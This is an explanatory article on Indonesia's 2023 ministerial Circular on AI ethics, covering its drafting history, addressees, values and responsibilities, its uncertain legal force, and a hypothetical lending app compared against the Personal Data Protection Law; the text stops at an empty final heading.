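# Indonesia's Circular Letter No. 9 of 2023 on the ethics of artificial intelligence

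## Where the Circular came from and whom it addresses

Circular Letter No. 9 of 2023 on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the Circular) is a short letter of guidance for businesses and public bodies that develop or use artificial intelligence (AI) in Indonesia. Budi Arie Setiadi, then Minister of Communication and Informatics, signed it on 19 December 2023. It lists ethical values and responsibilities but imposes no penalty of its own for ignoring them.

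### The basic terms

A circular letter (*surat edaran*) is an official letter in which an Indonesian authority gives guidance or direction. *The Resurgence of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a client note from the Jakarta law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners, places such letters outside the official hierarchy of Indonesian regulations, which is why lawyers disagree about their legal force.

An electronic system operator (*penyelenggara sistem elektronik*, or PSE) is anyone who runs an electronic system for users in Indonesia. The Government of Indonesia's 2019 regulation, *Peraturan Pemerintah tentang Penyelenggaraan Sistem dan Transaksi Elektronik*, defines an electronic system as a set of electronic devices and procedures for preparing, collecting, processing, analysing, storing, displaying or sending electronic information. That covers a bank's app, an online marketplace and a ministry's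 website. Public operators, which are state bodies, and private operators, which are mostly companies, all have to register. *Indonesia's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (New Zealand Embassy in Jakarta, 2023) reports that in 2022 the ministry told every internet service operating in the country, domestic or foreign, to register or face a ban. Brief bans on several internet and games companies followed, and Google and Meta eventually registered.

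KBLI is Indonesia's standard classification of business activities, with numbered codes that the government uses in licensing. Code 62015 covers AI-based programming. OSS, the government's online licensing system, describes this as consultation followed by analysis and programming that uses AI, and lists machine learning, natural language processing and expert systems as examples.

The ministry was called Kominfo, the Ministry of Communication and Informatics, when Budi Arie signed the Circular. Since late 2024 it has been Komdigi, the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs, under the Government of Indonesia's *Peraturan Presiden Republik Indonesia Nomor 174 Tahun 2024* (2024).

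### From the national strategy to a draft

The government launched a national strategy on 10 August 2020 to steer AI development until 2045. BPPT, the state agency for assessing and applying technology, presented it. The New Zealand Embassy in Jakarta lists "ethics and policies" among the strategy's four focus areas, with infrastructure and data, talent, and industrial research. The strategy noted that Indonesia had no provisions for overseeing AI and proposed a data ethics board, regulations and national standards.

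A strategy of this kind guides government and puts no duty on companies. Companies became subject to a duty through business licensing. On 1 April 2021 an earlier minister, Johnny G. Plate, signed Kominfo's *Peraturan Menteri Komunikasi dan Informatika Republik Indonesia Nomor 3 Tahun 2021* (2021), a long catalogue of standards for businesses ranging from courier agents to blockchain developers. A few of its pages cover firms under the business code KBLI 62015. These firms had to draw up and apply an internal policy on data and AI ethics. They also had to show their innovations to the public, for instance through demonstrations, and report on their business to the ministry every year. Each firm needed at least one expert who met the national competence standard for data science.

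These requirements were light. The ministry classed AI programming as a medium-low risk, so firms declared their own compliance, and officials supervised them by evaluating their yearly reports and following up complaints. From 2021 the ministry required Indonesian AI developers to have an ethics policy, but the standard did not specify what the policy should contain. The Circular makes most sense as a late attempt to fill that gap, since Budi Arie later told operators to use it when writing these internal policies.

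In 2022 BRIN, the national research agency that had absorbed BPPT, opened an AI and cybersecurity centre to draft new rules. KORIKA, a body that joins government, industry, academics and community groups, was helping. The New Zealand Embassy in Jakarta reported in July 2023 that these rules might become a presidential regulation by the end of that year. Instead, Kominfo had issued a circular letter by then.

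The ministry announced on 30 August 2023 that it was working on an ethical guideline. VOI's *Kominfo Godok Regulation On The Utilization Of AI Artificial Intelligence In Indonesia* reported remarks that the deputy minister, Nezar Patria, made the same day at a forum on personal data in Bali, which give some idea of officials' concerns. He acknowledged that web scraping helps developers train AI, but said it must stay within the law and named copyright and personal data as limits.

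Nezar did most of the public explaining that autumn. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the November issue of the ministry's magazine Kominfo Next, he named UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI as the government's point of reference. He also cited Singapore's model governance framework, China's new rules on generative AI and the European Union's AI Act, which was still being negotiated. He had attended the AI Safety Summit in Britain at the start of November, and he summed up the declaration adopted there as saying that AI should be safe, human-centred, trustworthy and responsible. The magazine uses the same four words to describe the aims of the draft circular.

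On 27 November the ministry held a focus group on the draft. Nezar said that it was also talking to academics, civil society and the ministries of health and education, and that journalists could send comments. He said existing law on electronic systems could be extended to AI, but he doubted it was an adequate response to the disruption, and he told the participants that Indonesia needed to start thinking about legally binding rules.

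A week later, on 5 December, he told reporters that the circular would come out that month, perhaps within days. It would be a "soft regulation", meaning official guidance without legal penalties, and Alfarizi and Febriati (2023) call it "just an ethical reference" in *Indonesia to Issue Circular on AI Code of Ethics This Month*.

A summary of the draft on Mondaq, a site where law firms publish updates, dates from about this time, since it cites ministry press releases of 5 and 6 December. The draft was meant to guide companies in AI consultation, analysis and programming, and in writing their internal policies on data and AI ethics, which repeats the 2021 requirement almost word for word. It also used the 2021 regulation's definition of AI as a form of programming on a computer device for careful processing of data, which is broad enough that it might cover a good spreadsheet. The draft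 listed six values and some responsibilities, including ensuring that AI does not replace human existence. It contained no sanctions, and the ministry was still settling some points and expecting comments.

Budi Arie signed the final version on 19 December, 22 days after the focus group, and presented it to the press in Jakarta on Friday 22 December. ANTARA, the national news agency, reported him as saying that the text had gone through many stages of discussion with the industry and that the participants had agreed on its values. That may be true, since the ministry had announced the project in August and had time for earlier talks. But the final text differs in substance from the early-December draft. It lists nine values instead of six, omits "democracy", and addresses a wider audience.

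### The minister's reasons

Budi Arie presented the Circular as a response to the rapid spread of AI in daily life. He began his case at the press conference with economic estimates, saying that AI would generate 142.3 billion US dollars in value worldwide in 2023. He expected it to add up to 1 trillion dollars to the output of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, by 2030, with 366 billion of that coming from Indonesia.

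These are forecasts, and the ministry handled them loosely. The magazine Kominfo Next had printed the same numbers a month earlier, crediting the Indonesian figure to the data company Statista and the consultancy Kearney, among others. One passage gives the trillion dollars as the market value of AI in the region, while another gives Indonesia's 366 billion as a contribution to economic growth. An industry's sales are not the same as the output it adds to an economy. The figures mainly show how much the ministry believed was at stake.

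The minister also named two harms, bias in information and the loss of jobs in some sectors through automation. He said governance was becoming more necessary if people were to use AI safely and productively. Nezar gave a longer list of harms in the magazine. He cited a count of 95,820 deepfake videos (fabricated footage) in circulation worldwide in 2023, an increase of 550 percent since 2019, and warned of fraud, pornography and disinformation. He also said that 22.1 percent of Indonesian workers, across various sectors, were using AI in their work.

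Neither man argued that guidance alone would deal with any of this. Budi Arie called the Circular a first step.

### Who the addressees are

Assegaf Hamzah & Partners list three groups of addressees: businesses under KBLI 62015, public electronic system operators and private electronic system operators. The draft named only the first group. This is the largest change between the two versions, because the first group is specialist AI developers, while the other two include most organisations with a digital service.

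Ministry officials had described a wider audience for some time before the text included it. In November, Kominfo Next described a guide for organisations and companies that use AI, "in particular" those under KBLI 62015. On 5 December, Nezar spoke of guidance for businesses and for general use by the public, covering AI from a system's design to its use.

The drafters did not, however, widen the activity that the Circular covers. InfoKomputer's *Usai SE Etika AI Terbit, Kominfo Siapkan Regulasi Khusus Atur AI* reproduces the operative text of the final Circular, and its sentence on scope matches the one Mondaq reports from the draft. Both limit the activity to consultation, analysis and programming, and list the same technologies, from machine learning to robotics. The Circular therefore now addresses every operator, including the many that never carry out this activity.

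It is unclear whether the Circular covers a private hospital that buys an AI tool for sorting patients and writes no code itself. If the hospital runs an online booking system, it is an electronic system operator, but it does no AI programming. The minister's description of the target in Susanto (2023), *Indonesia Regulates the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Digital Industry*, suggests that the hospital is not covered, since he refers to businesses involved in AI-based programming at public and private operators. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners likewise see a need for internal ethics guidelines only at operators that carry out AI programming. However, the draft defined the "implementation" of AI to include marketing and use as well as research and product development, and several of the final responsibilities, such as preventing racism, make as much sense for a user as for a developer.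 The narrow reading, which excludes the hospital, fits the sentence on scope better, but the broad one fits what officials had been saying they wanted, and a cautious hospital would probably follow it.

Foreign companies raise a similar problem. VOI's *Kominfo Officially Issues Ministerial Circular On Artificial Intelligence Ethics* reports that Budi Arie said on 22 December that the Circular applies throughout Indonesian territory, including to foreign platforms such as Meta and Google. In the Indonesian wording that Djawanews printed, he said only that such platforms "ought to" (*harusnya*) pay attention to the ethical guidance as long as they operate in the country.

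The draft would not have covered a platform run from California unless the platform had a local subsidiary that did AI programming, because the 2021 standard for KBLI 62015 covers only businesses with Indonesian legal personality. The Circular added private operators, which brings in Meta and Google, since both had registered as such. The position of unregistered companies was less clear. In July 2023 the New Zealand Embassy in Jakarta noted that the government had not yet determined whether OpenAI's ChatGPT was an electronic system. The embassy thought the service would have to register if it earned revenue in Indonesia, for example from paid subscriptions.

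The three groups also had different obligations before the Circular. A KBLI 62015 firm already needed an ethics policy under its licensing standard, and the Circular set out what that policy should contain. The 2021 regulation did not require such a policy from operators outside that code. Budi Arie said he hoped operators would still use the Circular to write internal policies.

Komdigi's *Peraturan Menteri Komunikasi dan Digital Republik Indonesia Nomor 15 Tahun 2025* (2025), which the minister Meutya Hafid signed on 20 October 2025, has since revoked the 2021 licensing regulation. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence in Indonesia*, the new regulation still requires KBLI 62015 firms to create and apply an internal policy on data and AI ethics. However, Rajah & Tann Asia's *Recalibrating Business Activities under KBLI 2025* explains that the 2025 edition of the classification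 moves AI programming to code 62194, so the Circular now identifies its original audience by a superseded code. Lawyers seem to treat this as a change of label. A 2026 tracker by the law firm Morrison Foerster still lists the Circular as guidance for "AI-based programming businesses" and for public and private operators, without mentioning the code.

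## What the Circular asks: its values and responsibilities

The Circular's operative part is only about 500 words long in Indonesian. Susanto divides it into ethical values, the implementation of those values, and responsibility in using and developing AI. The translations below are based on InfoKomputer's reprint of this text, not the ministry's official copy. The reprint leaves out the letter's opening and closing, so the definitions come from law firms' summaries.

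### The definitions

The Circular keeps the draft's definition of AI as programming for the careful processing of data and adds data analysis to it, according to *Ethical Guidelines on Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Indonesia*, an article by the Jakarta law firm HBT. HBT considers the definition broader than those in the European Union, Australia and Singapore. It is broad because it doesn't mention learning from data or working with some autonomy, which is how most people would tell AI from ordinary software. Read literally, however, the word "careful" could exclude a chatbot that invents court cases, though the ministry presumably didn't intend that.

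The other defined term is *penyelenggaraan*, which lawyers translate as "implementation". According to SSEK's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Indonesia* (2024), it keeps the broad meaning it had in the draft, from research to use. Most of the values begin with this noun, as in "the implementation of AI needs to pay attention to" equality or human rights, so readers have to infer who should do this. Transparency is the only one of the nine values that comes with named actors, which are businesses and electronic system operators.

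### The nine values

The Circular's operative text numbers its values from one to nine, but press reports and legal commentaries differ on the count. ANTARA's *Kemenkominfo luncurkan pedoman etika AI* (2023) named six: inclusivity, accessibility, security, humanity, credibility and accountability. InfoKomputer's *Kominfo Sebut Surat Edaran Tata Kelola AI Jadi Pelengkap UU ITE PDP* gave five in January 2024. Two chapters by lawyers at the firm ABNR also differ. Deradjat, Timur and colleagues (2025) list nine values in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, while the firm's chapter in *TMT 2025* appears to list eleven because it splits two compound values.

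The Circular gives no examples of compliance, so the last column of the table gives examples of what a firm might do. The ministry has not endorsed them.

| Value | What the text asks | What a firm might do |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusivity (*inklusivitas*) | Pay attention to equality, justice and peace when producing information and innovations for the common good | Test a speech-recognition tool on regional accents before release |
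| Humanity (*kemanusiaan*) | Pay attention to humanity while protecting human rights, social relations, and people's beliefs and opinions | Stop a chatbot from ridiculing a user's religion |
| Security (*keamanan*) | Pay attention to the security of users and data, and put users' rights first, so that nobody suffers harm | Limit which employees can open the chat logs used in training |
| Accessibility (*aksesibilitas*) | Be inclusive and non-discriminatory, with an equal right of access for every user | Make an AI app work with screen readers for blind users |
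| Transparency (*transparansi*) | Be transparent about the data used, to prevent its misuse | Publish a description of where the training data came from |
| Credibility and accountability (*kredibilitas dan akuntabilitas*) | Put out only information that the public can trust and that someone can answer for | Have an editor check AI-written news summaries |
| Personal data protection (*pelindungan data pribadi*) | Ensure protection of personal data as legislation provides | Check for a lawful basis before training on customer records |
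| Sustainable development and environment (*pembangunan dan lingkungan berkelanjutan*) | Consider carefully the effects on people, the environment and other living things | Estimate the electricity that training a model will use |
| Intellectual property (*kekayaan intelektual*) | Follow the principles of intellectual property protection in legislation | Keep a record of whose copyrighted works went into a model |

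The Circular words some values more strongly than others. For inclusivity, humanity and security, it uses *perlu memperhatikan*, "needs to pay attention to". It uses *harus*, "must", twice, to require that firms protect personal data in line with legislation and that information produced by AI be trustworthy and accountable when it reaches the public. The data protection requirement only repeats a duty that firms already had under the Personal Data Protection Law of 2022. The public information requirement goes further, at least as written, because it would cover any false statement that a company's chatbot makes to customers.

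English summaries tend to make this language stronger. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners write that developers "must consider" equality and justice, and SSEK's lawyers write that the Circular "obliges" every implementation of AI to be based on the nine values. HBT's "should observe" is closer to the Indonesian. A compliance officer who read only the English summaries could easily overestimate how much the ministry demanded.

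Transparency has the weakest verb of any value in the Circular. The text provides that businesses and operators *dapat* ("can" or "may") give access to users who are entitled to know how a developer handled data, but it does not specify which users are entitled. It also covers only data, so it does not help a patient who wants to know why a system ranked her case as less urgent, or a reader who wants to know whether a machine wrote an article. The deputy minister, Nezar Patria, apparently had something wider in mind, since VOI reports that his example of transparency was declaring that a product is generative AI. That request is sensible, but the operative text does not include it.

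The intellectual property value refers companies to existing law, which leaves the hardest questions open. The law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners identifies three: whether a developer may train a model on other people's works, who the author of a model's output is, and who owns that output. In January 2024 the law firm found no clear rule on any of these questions and urged the Ministry of Law and Human Rights to issue guidance. Until the ministry did so, a developer could follow this value and still not know whether it needed a licence for its training data.

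The ministry dropped democracy from the draft's list of values and added accessibility, personal data protection, sustainable development and intellectual property. Accessibility is fourth in the final list, as democracy was in the draft list given in Mondaq's *Draft Circular Letter on Ethical Guidelines for Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The text on accessibility is about every user having the same right to use AI. The drafters may have kept an idea of equal access under a new name, but the ministry does not seem to have explained the change.

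Haryanto (2024), in *Clear and timely regulation key to Indonesia's AI ecosystem*, an opinion piece for The Jakarta Post, finds the nine values in line with international principles such as UNESCO's. HBT's lawyers also find them broadly similar to other countries' principles, though they think Singapore's are more focused and practical. The similarity matters little, because almost every government that has written AI principles has endorsed fairness, safety and transparency. They differ in what they then ask companies to do.

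### Carrying the values out

The part on implementation has six points, several of which restate the values. AI work should follow the ethical principles and codes that apply to businesses and operators. Those involved should protect one another's data privacy so that no one is harmed. AI programming should support human activity, and people should use AI to solve problems and do their jobs more creatively.

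The other two points contain something new. One concerns public education programmes that cover technical skills as well as the ethical, humanitarian and social aspects of AI. The Circular describes these as part of developers' responsibility to help develop Indonesia's human resources, whereas most AI guidelines leave public education to governments. Read literally, this responsibility would apply even to a three-person startup, but the text sets no minimum, so a free webinar might be enough.

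Under the remaining point, the government, those who implement AI and users are all to carry out supervision to prevent misuse of AI and uses that break the law. Mondaq's summary of the draft mentions supervision of AI programming but not who should carry it out, so the final text is a little more definite. It still doesn't name a ministry or agency for the government's share, or explain how users, who rarely see a system's code or training data, could supervise anything beyond what appears on their screens.

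### The seven responsibilities

The responsibilities come as a list of verbs without a subject, much like a job description. Only the item on information names who should act, and it names developers. Deradjat and colleagues assign responsibilities to businesses and to public and private operators, which is the natural reading because the ministry addressed the letter to them. The list never uses *wajib*, the usual word for a legal duty in Indonesian legislation. Some items are nevertheless worded as duties, and others as little more than encouragement:

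- **Protecting the public**, particularly in the use of data. This is worded as a duty, but with no minimum level of protection.
- **Keeping AI from deciding matters that concern humanity.** The verb is "ensure", the firmest in the list.
- **Preventing racism and every kind of act that harms people.** This too is worded as a duty, and a very wide one.
- **Using AI to improve innovation and problem-solving.** This is an encouragement that almost any product would satisfy.
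- **Meeting regulatory obligations on AI**, to protect users' safety and rights in digital media. This is a duty, but one that depends on other rules. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners read it as referring to future AI regulations.
- **Providing information about the development of AI**, to prevent harm. This is a duty on developers.
- **Paying attention to risk management and crisis management** when developing AI. This is closer to encouragement.

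Lawyers disagree most over how to translate the item on decisions. Under the Indonesian text, AI should not act as *penentu kebijakan dan/atau pengambil keputusan yang menyangkut kemanusiaan* (a determinant of policy or a maker of decisions concerning humanity). HBT and Assegaf Hamzah & Partners both translate this as a ban on AI as the "sole determinant". The Indonesian has no word for "sole", and Deradjat and colleagues leave it out.

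The two readings can lead to different results. Suppose a local government uses a model to choose which families receive food aid, and an official approves its list each morning without looking at the files. The "sole" reading would seem to allow this, because a person took part and the model was not the sole determinant. Under the literal wording, it looks like a breach, because the model in effect made the decision. The literal reading fits the text better, but the "sole" reading is more workable and closer to how many other countries treat automated decisions, which may be why two firms arrived at it.

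Literasi Hukum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Its Impact on the Legal Profession* uses the wording without "sole" and concludes that AI may give a judge recommendations but cannot replace the judge's decision. Both readings support that conclusion, so it does not help to choose between them.

The scope of "concerning humanity" is also unclear. *Kemanusiaan* can mean humanity in the sense of human dignity, which would limit the item to grave matters such as criminal punishment or medical treatment. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners write of decisions involving "human livelihood", which would include hiring and dismissal. The final wording is still better than the draft's phrase about not replacing human existence.

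The item on discrimination names only racism. Sex, religion and disability are covered only by the general wording on harm and by the accessibility value, under which AI should be non-discriminatory. Rianthi and Kurniawan (2025), in *Problems of Legal Certainty in the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a model can discriminate without anyone intending it, because it can pick up bias from historical data. A firm can find such bias only by testing for it, for example by comparing error rates between groups, but the Circular does not mention testing.

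The item on information is confusingly structured. Developers should provide information to prevent negative effects and losses for users, the ministry or the public. Those are the parties that might be harmed, and the text doesn't specify who should receive the information, what it should contain or when it is due. A developer that discovered a dangerous fault could post a notice on its website, write to the ministry or tell its corporate clients, and claim in each case to have followed the Circular. The wording is even milder in ANTARA's account of the minister's press conference, where developers "can" share the results of their work.

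The ministry weakened its draft provision on risk management. In the draft, it asked firms to prepare a risk management strategy to keep users safe and deal with accidents. An official or a customer can ask to see such a strategy. In the final version, the ministry asks firms only to pay attention to risk management, although it adds crisis management.

### What the text leaves out

The operative text has no risk tiers. The same nine values and seven responsibilities apply to a spam filter and to a program that helps doctors diagnose cancer. The European Union's draft AI Act, which HBT uses as a comparison, sorted applications by risk. The operative text also sets no measurable standards, such as a maximum error rate or a minimum level of security, so it would be hard to prove either that a firm had complied or that it had not.

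The text does not require audits or oblige firms to send their ethics policies to the ministry or report incidents to it. It provides no complaints procedure for people harmed by an AI system. It names no body to enforce the values, and the point on supervision refers only to "the government". The letter's opening and closing are unlikely to fill these gaps, since the summaries by HBT, SSEK and Assegaf Hamzah & Partners mention no such provisions.

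Rianthi and Kurniawan say the Circular also omits liability for AI errors and rules for particular sectors. Their article should be read with some caution, because they misstate the Circular's title and credit it with operational guidelines for small businesses that the operative text does not contain. They are right that the Circular does not settle who is liable for AI errors, but SSEK's lawyers explain that Indonesia's general law on electronic systems already holds the operator responsible unless the user was negligent.

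On 4 December 2023, the same month as the Circular, Indonesia's Financial Services Authority (OJK) published a more detailed ethics code on AI for financial technology companies. The Circular's brevity and lack of sanctions therefore do not fully explain these gaps. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners count 37 supporting factors under the code's basic principles. HBT's summary of the code includes items a company could check itself against, such as a mechanism for recovering from cyberattacks and staff who can control the AI and explain it to consumers.

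OJK later went further for banks with its *Tata Kelola Kecerdasan Artifisial Perbankan Indonesia*, which has chapters on principles, on risk management and governance, on implementation, and on supervision and audit. But Sianturi, Syahrasyid and Setiawan think algorithmic decisions need comprehensive rules on accountability, and they find that the Circular and the banking guide together fall short of this.

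A later regulation on electronic commerce contains some of what the Circular lacks, in binding form. According to Morrison Foerster, the regulation, effective from 8 June 2026, requires businesses to tell consumers when they use AI to generate or recommend goods and services. Online commerce platforms must also maintain internal AI governance proportionate to risk and give people a way to complain about AI-generated information or have it corrected.

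Nandini, a legislative drafter in the ministry's Legal Bureau, explains in *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial* why the ministry was preparing a presidential regulation on AI ethics. Nandini acknowledges that Indonesia did not yet have a national and systematic ethical guideline covering the principles, values and governance of AI. The Circular had already been in effect since December 2023.

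## Does the Circular oblige anyone?

The Circular probably obliges no one on its own, although it can have an indirect effect through other laws. The minister who signed it, the ministry's lawyers and the law firms that advise companies have each described its legal force differently.

### Three readings

Budi Arie gave the strictest reading of the Circular. According to VOI, he said at the press conference on 22 December 2023 that it was in effect and that businesses and operators were to comply with it. The authorities could deal with violations under the Electronic Information and Transactions Law (ITE Law), the general law on online conduct, and the Personal Data Protection Law (PDP Law). This position has considerable merit, because the minister responsible for the sector had told named groups what he expected of them, and some of the worst conduct that the Circular covers, such as misuse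 of personal data, was already illegal.

Reports of the minister's remarks leave it unclear what would bring a penalty. ANTARA (2023) wrote that companies that violate the Circular could face sanctions under the applicable regulations. But the same report quotes the minister as saying that the Circular was not legally binding, and that AI developers and users therefore had to comply with laws such as the ITE and PDP Laws. On that version, the authorities would punish a company for breaking a statute, and the Circular would add nothing to the offence. InfoKomputer has the same mismatch in Indonesian, so translation doesn't explain it.

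Nandini, of the ministry's Legal Bureau, told a university student in written answers that circulars have limited normative force because they contain no sanctions and stand outside the hierarchy of legislation. Nandini considers them effective as interim guidance for aligning behaviour, but not a replacement for binding rules. This reading carries some weight because the ministry's own lawyers have little reason to play down its letters.

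The stronger of Nandini's two reasons is the Circular's legal rank. The lack of sanctions does not show that a text is not binding, because legislators write many duties without attaching a penalty.

Among the law firms, Assegaf Hamzah & Partners goes furthest towards treating the Circular as binding. It describes a circular letter as inward-looking and binding only on its specific addressees, which would mean that the Circular binds the groups it names, at least in theory. But the firm finds only one key requirement in it, to base AI programming on ethics by writing and applying an internal policy. It adds that the ministry acknowledges having no real enforcement power until a binding regulation exists. Morrison Foerster calls the Circular nonbinding, and Deradjat and colleagues describe it as general guidance. The more cautious reading is practical for a company because an ethics policy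 costs little to write, and having one removes the need to settle whether it was compulsory.

### The rank of a circular letter

Law No. 12 of 2011 sets out how Indonesia makes legislation. Article 7 ranks the main types from highest to lowest: the constitution, decrees of the People's Consultative Assembly, statutes, government regulations, presidential regulations, provincial regulations, and regency or city regulations. Circular letters are not on the list, and Law No. 13 of 2022, the latest amendment that Nandini cites, did not add them.

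Ministerial regulations are also missing from the list, yet they bind, so the Circular's absence does not settle whether it does. Article 8 recognises regulations by ministers and many other bodies if a higher rule requires them or the body acted within its authority. A defender of the Circular could argue that a communications minister writing about AI was acting within his authority.

However, Article 8 covers only legislation, which Article 1 defines as written rules containing generally binding legal norms, made by an authorised body through a procedure laid down in legislation. A ministerial regulation fits this definition. Komdigi's 2025 licensing regulation, for example, has numbered articles, cites its legal basis and provides for its publication in the state gazette. A circular letter does not go through this procedure, which is largely why ministries can issue one quickly.

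National Archives (ANRI) Regulation No. 5 of 2021 sets general rules for official correspondence. As Nandini explains, it treats a circular as an official document through which a leader passes on instructions or directions. This makes the Circular a proper act of the ministry, but it is hard to see how rules on government correspondence could give it power over private companies.

Indonesian scholars call texts of this kind *peraturan kebijakan*, or policy rules, after the Dutch *beleidsregels*. *Kewenangan Yudikatif dalam Pengujian Peraturan Kebijakan* (Nalle, 2013) reviews scholars' opinions on these rules. Officials make them at their discretion, typically because existing legislation does not cover a problem. Bagir Manan, a constitutional lawyer, holds that policy rules have legal relevance but bind only the administration. Philipus Hadjon, an administrative lawyer, agrees that they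 do not directly bind the public, and adds that officials must depart from them when special and urgent circumstances require it.

Nalle's conclusion about circulars closely fits this one. He argues that a circular is guidance from a superior to subordinates, so it does not bind the public even when the government addresses it to them. He concludes that the government is liable if officials enforce such a circular anyway and someone suffers a loss.

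On Nalle's account, the Circular could bind only officials who answer to the minister. This is a problem for Assegaf Hamzah & Partners' reading, because naming a company as an addressee does not make it the minister's subordinate. Google does not answer to him, and neither does the health ministry, which the Circular also addresses if it runs a website. One could reply that AI programming firms operate under the minister's supervision and so have a closer relationship to him than the general public does. But his power over them comes from licensing legislation, and he would have it without the Circular.

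### Whether a court could strike it down

The Supreme Court can review legislation that ranks below a statute. If circulars are not legislation, the Court should not be able to review them. Most of the scholars Nalle cites take this view, but Abdul Latief thinks the Court can review policy rules because they regulate conduct and bind indirectly.

The Court has reviewed a 2009 circular in which the Directorate General of Minerals, Coal and Geothermal asked governors, regents and mayors to stop issuing new mining licences until the government had issued a regulation under the new Mining Law. Isran Noor challenged the circular on behalf of East Kutai regency, arguing that the Mining Law gave regencies the power to issue licences and that a circular could not suspend that power.

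In decision No. 23 P/HUM/2009, the Court accepted that the circular was not in the statutory ranking, but still classed it as a valid form of legislation that had to comply with higher law. It found that the circular conflicted with the Mining Law, declared it invalid and ordered the energy minister to revoke it.

Nalle thinks the Court was mistaken. The statute then in force recognised regulations by certain listed bodies, which did not include directors general. He also argues that the Court should have looked at the form of the text, since legislation has articles and an order for publication, which circulars lack. The first objection is weaker against the AI Circular, because ministers are on the list, but the second would still be a problem.

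The Court has not been consistent. *Pengujian Surat Edaran Oleh Mahkamah Agung Republik Indonesia*, a law thesis at Gadjah Mada University, compares the mining case with decision No. 48 P/HUM/2016. It finds that the judges interpreted the law broadly in 2009 but kept to its wording in 2016. It concludes that officials have no legal justification for putting generally binding norms in a circular.

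It is therefore hard to predict how the Court would treat the AI Circular. A challenge seems unlikely, because a software company loses little by ignoring the Circular, whereas the mining circular took a power away from East Kutai. A company that did sue would also have to ask the Court to treat the Circular as legislation in order to have it struck down.

### Legal effect by other routes

The ITE Law gives the ministry its most direct way to enforce the Circular. The law's second amendment, *Undang-Undang Republik Indonesia Nomor 1 Tahun 2024* (2024), came about two weeks after the Circular and lists an "ethical" digital space among its aims. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners explain that the new Article 40A makes the government responsible for a fair, accountable, safe and innovative digital ecosystem. To that end, the government can order operators to adjust their systems or take other specific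 action, and operators must comply. A senior ministry official has indicated that the ministry could use this power if it thinks an operator is not following the AI ethics requirements. The law firm understands that the drafters deliberately kept the wording broad.

If the ministry gave an operator an order under Article 40A, the operator's duty would come from that order. The Circular would only help explain why the ministry gave it, though that is still a real effect for a nonbinding letter. An operator has more reason to worry about Article 40A than about anything in the Circular.

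The PDP Law's duties apply whether or not the Circular exists. Chambers explains that the law does not treat an AI system as a legal subject, so the party that deploys the system is the data controller and is responsible for what the system does with personal data.

The Circular also has some influence through licensing, because specialist developers must have an ethics policy and the Circular is the obvious model for one. But as Chambers describes the requirement, the policy does not have to follow the Circular's nine values, so a firm could presumably use a different list.

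A court might also use the Circular to judge how careful a company had been. The deputy minister, Nezar Patria, suggested something close to this at a forum in January 2024. According to InfoKomputer (2024), he said that in a case under another law, such as the ITE, PDP or copyright law, the penalty would be lighter for those who had followed the ethical values and heavier for those who had violated them.

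A claimant in a civil suit could cite the Circular as evidence of what a careful developer does. Indonesian courts can treat a lack of due care as an unlawful act under Article 1365 of the Civil Code, even where no statute forbids the conduct. The Circular's vagueness would weaken the claim, since a company can easily argue that it "paid attention" to equality. Neither Nandini nor Morrison Foerster mentions a judgment that uses the Circular this way, but neither set out to list court cases, so this is only weak evidence that none exists.

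### A lending app that rejects one district

Suppose a lending app trains a model on its past loans. Two years earlier, a flood ruined many borrowers in one district, so the model has learned to treat an address there as a sign of default. It now rejects every applicant from the district, including a market trader who repaid all her earlier loans on time, and no employee reviews the decisions.

The company is a private operator that programs its own AI, so the Circular addresses it however its scope is interpreted. The company's conduct conflicts with the accessibility value, under which AI should be non-discriminatory. It may also conflict with the responsibility to keep AI from deciding matters that concern humanity, if a trader's livelihood counts as one. The item on racism would be relevant if the district's residents came mostly from one ethnic group. These provisions don't give the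 trader a way to contest the refusal.

She has more legal options under the PDP Law, the Republic of Indonesia's *Undang-Undang Republik Indonesia Nomor 27 Tahun 2022 tentang Pelindungan Data Pribadi* (2022).

| Question | The Circular | The PDP Law |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model decide alone? | Not on matters "concerning humanity" | Yes, but the person can object if the decision has a legal or significant effect (Article 10) |
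| Does the lender have to assess the risks? | It should pay attention to risk management | Yes, if the processing carries a high risk (Article 34) |
| Can she see her data? | The lender "can" give access to entitled users | Yes, within 72 hours of her request (Article 32) |
| Can she claim damages? | No provision | Yes, for a breach in the processing of her data (Article 12) |
| What is the maximum fine? | None | 2 percent of annual revenue (Article 57) |

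Article 10 seems to apply directly to her case. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, and the article's official explanation includes a person's location and economic condition among the data used for profiling. Article 15 makes an exception for financial sector supervision, but only as part of state administration, so a private lender should not be able to rely on it.

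The right is nonetheless weak. A lender could have a clerk click "confirm" on each rejection and argue that the decision was no longer solely automated. The article also does not require the lender to explain or reconsider a rejection, and it leaves the procedure for objections to a government regulation.

The duty to assess risks is firmer. Article 34 treats processing as high-risk if it involves automated decisions with significant effects, scoring of individuals, or special categories of data. Under Article 4, those categories include personal financial data. The lending app probably meets all three descriptions.

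Article 57 provides for written warnings, temporary suspension of processing, deletion of data and fines. For a lender with annual revenue of 500 billion rupiah, the maximum fine would be 10 billion. These sanctions apply to breaches of listed controller duties, which include the risk assessment in Article 34 but not the right to object in Article 10. A lender would therefore risk a fine for skipping the assessment, but not for dismissing the trader's objection alone. Enforcement also depends on a data protection authority, which the government had not yet set up when Deradjat and colleagues wrote in 2025.

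A lender could go further and comply fully with the PDP Law. It could have a lawful basis for using the data, carry out the assessment and hear the trader's objection, but still reject her again, along with the rest of the district. The law regulates how companies handle personal data and contains no general ban on discriminatory decisions.

This is awkward for the minister's position, because the lender would have gone against the Circular without necessarily breaking the PDP Law. The ministry could still order the lender to change the model under Article 40A of the ITE Law. OJK, the financial regulator, might also act under its consumer protection rules. Its 2023 ethics code, which is also guidance, calls for non-discriminatory treatment of consumers.

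### Where the readings part

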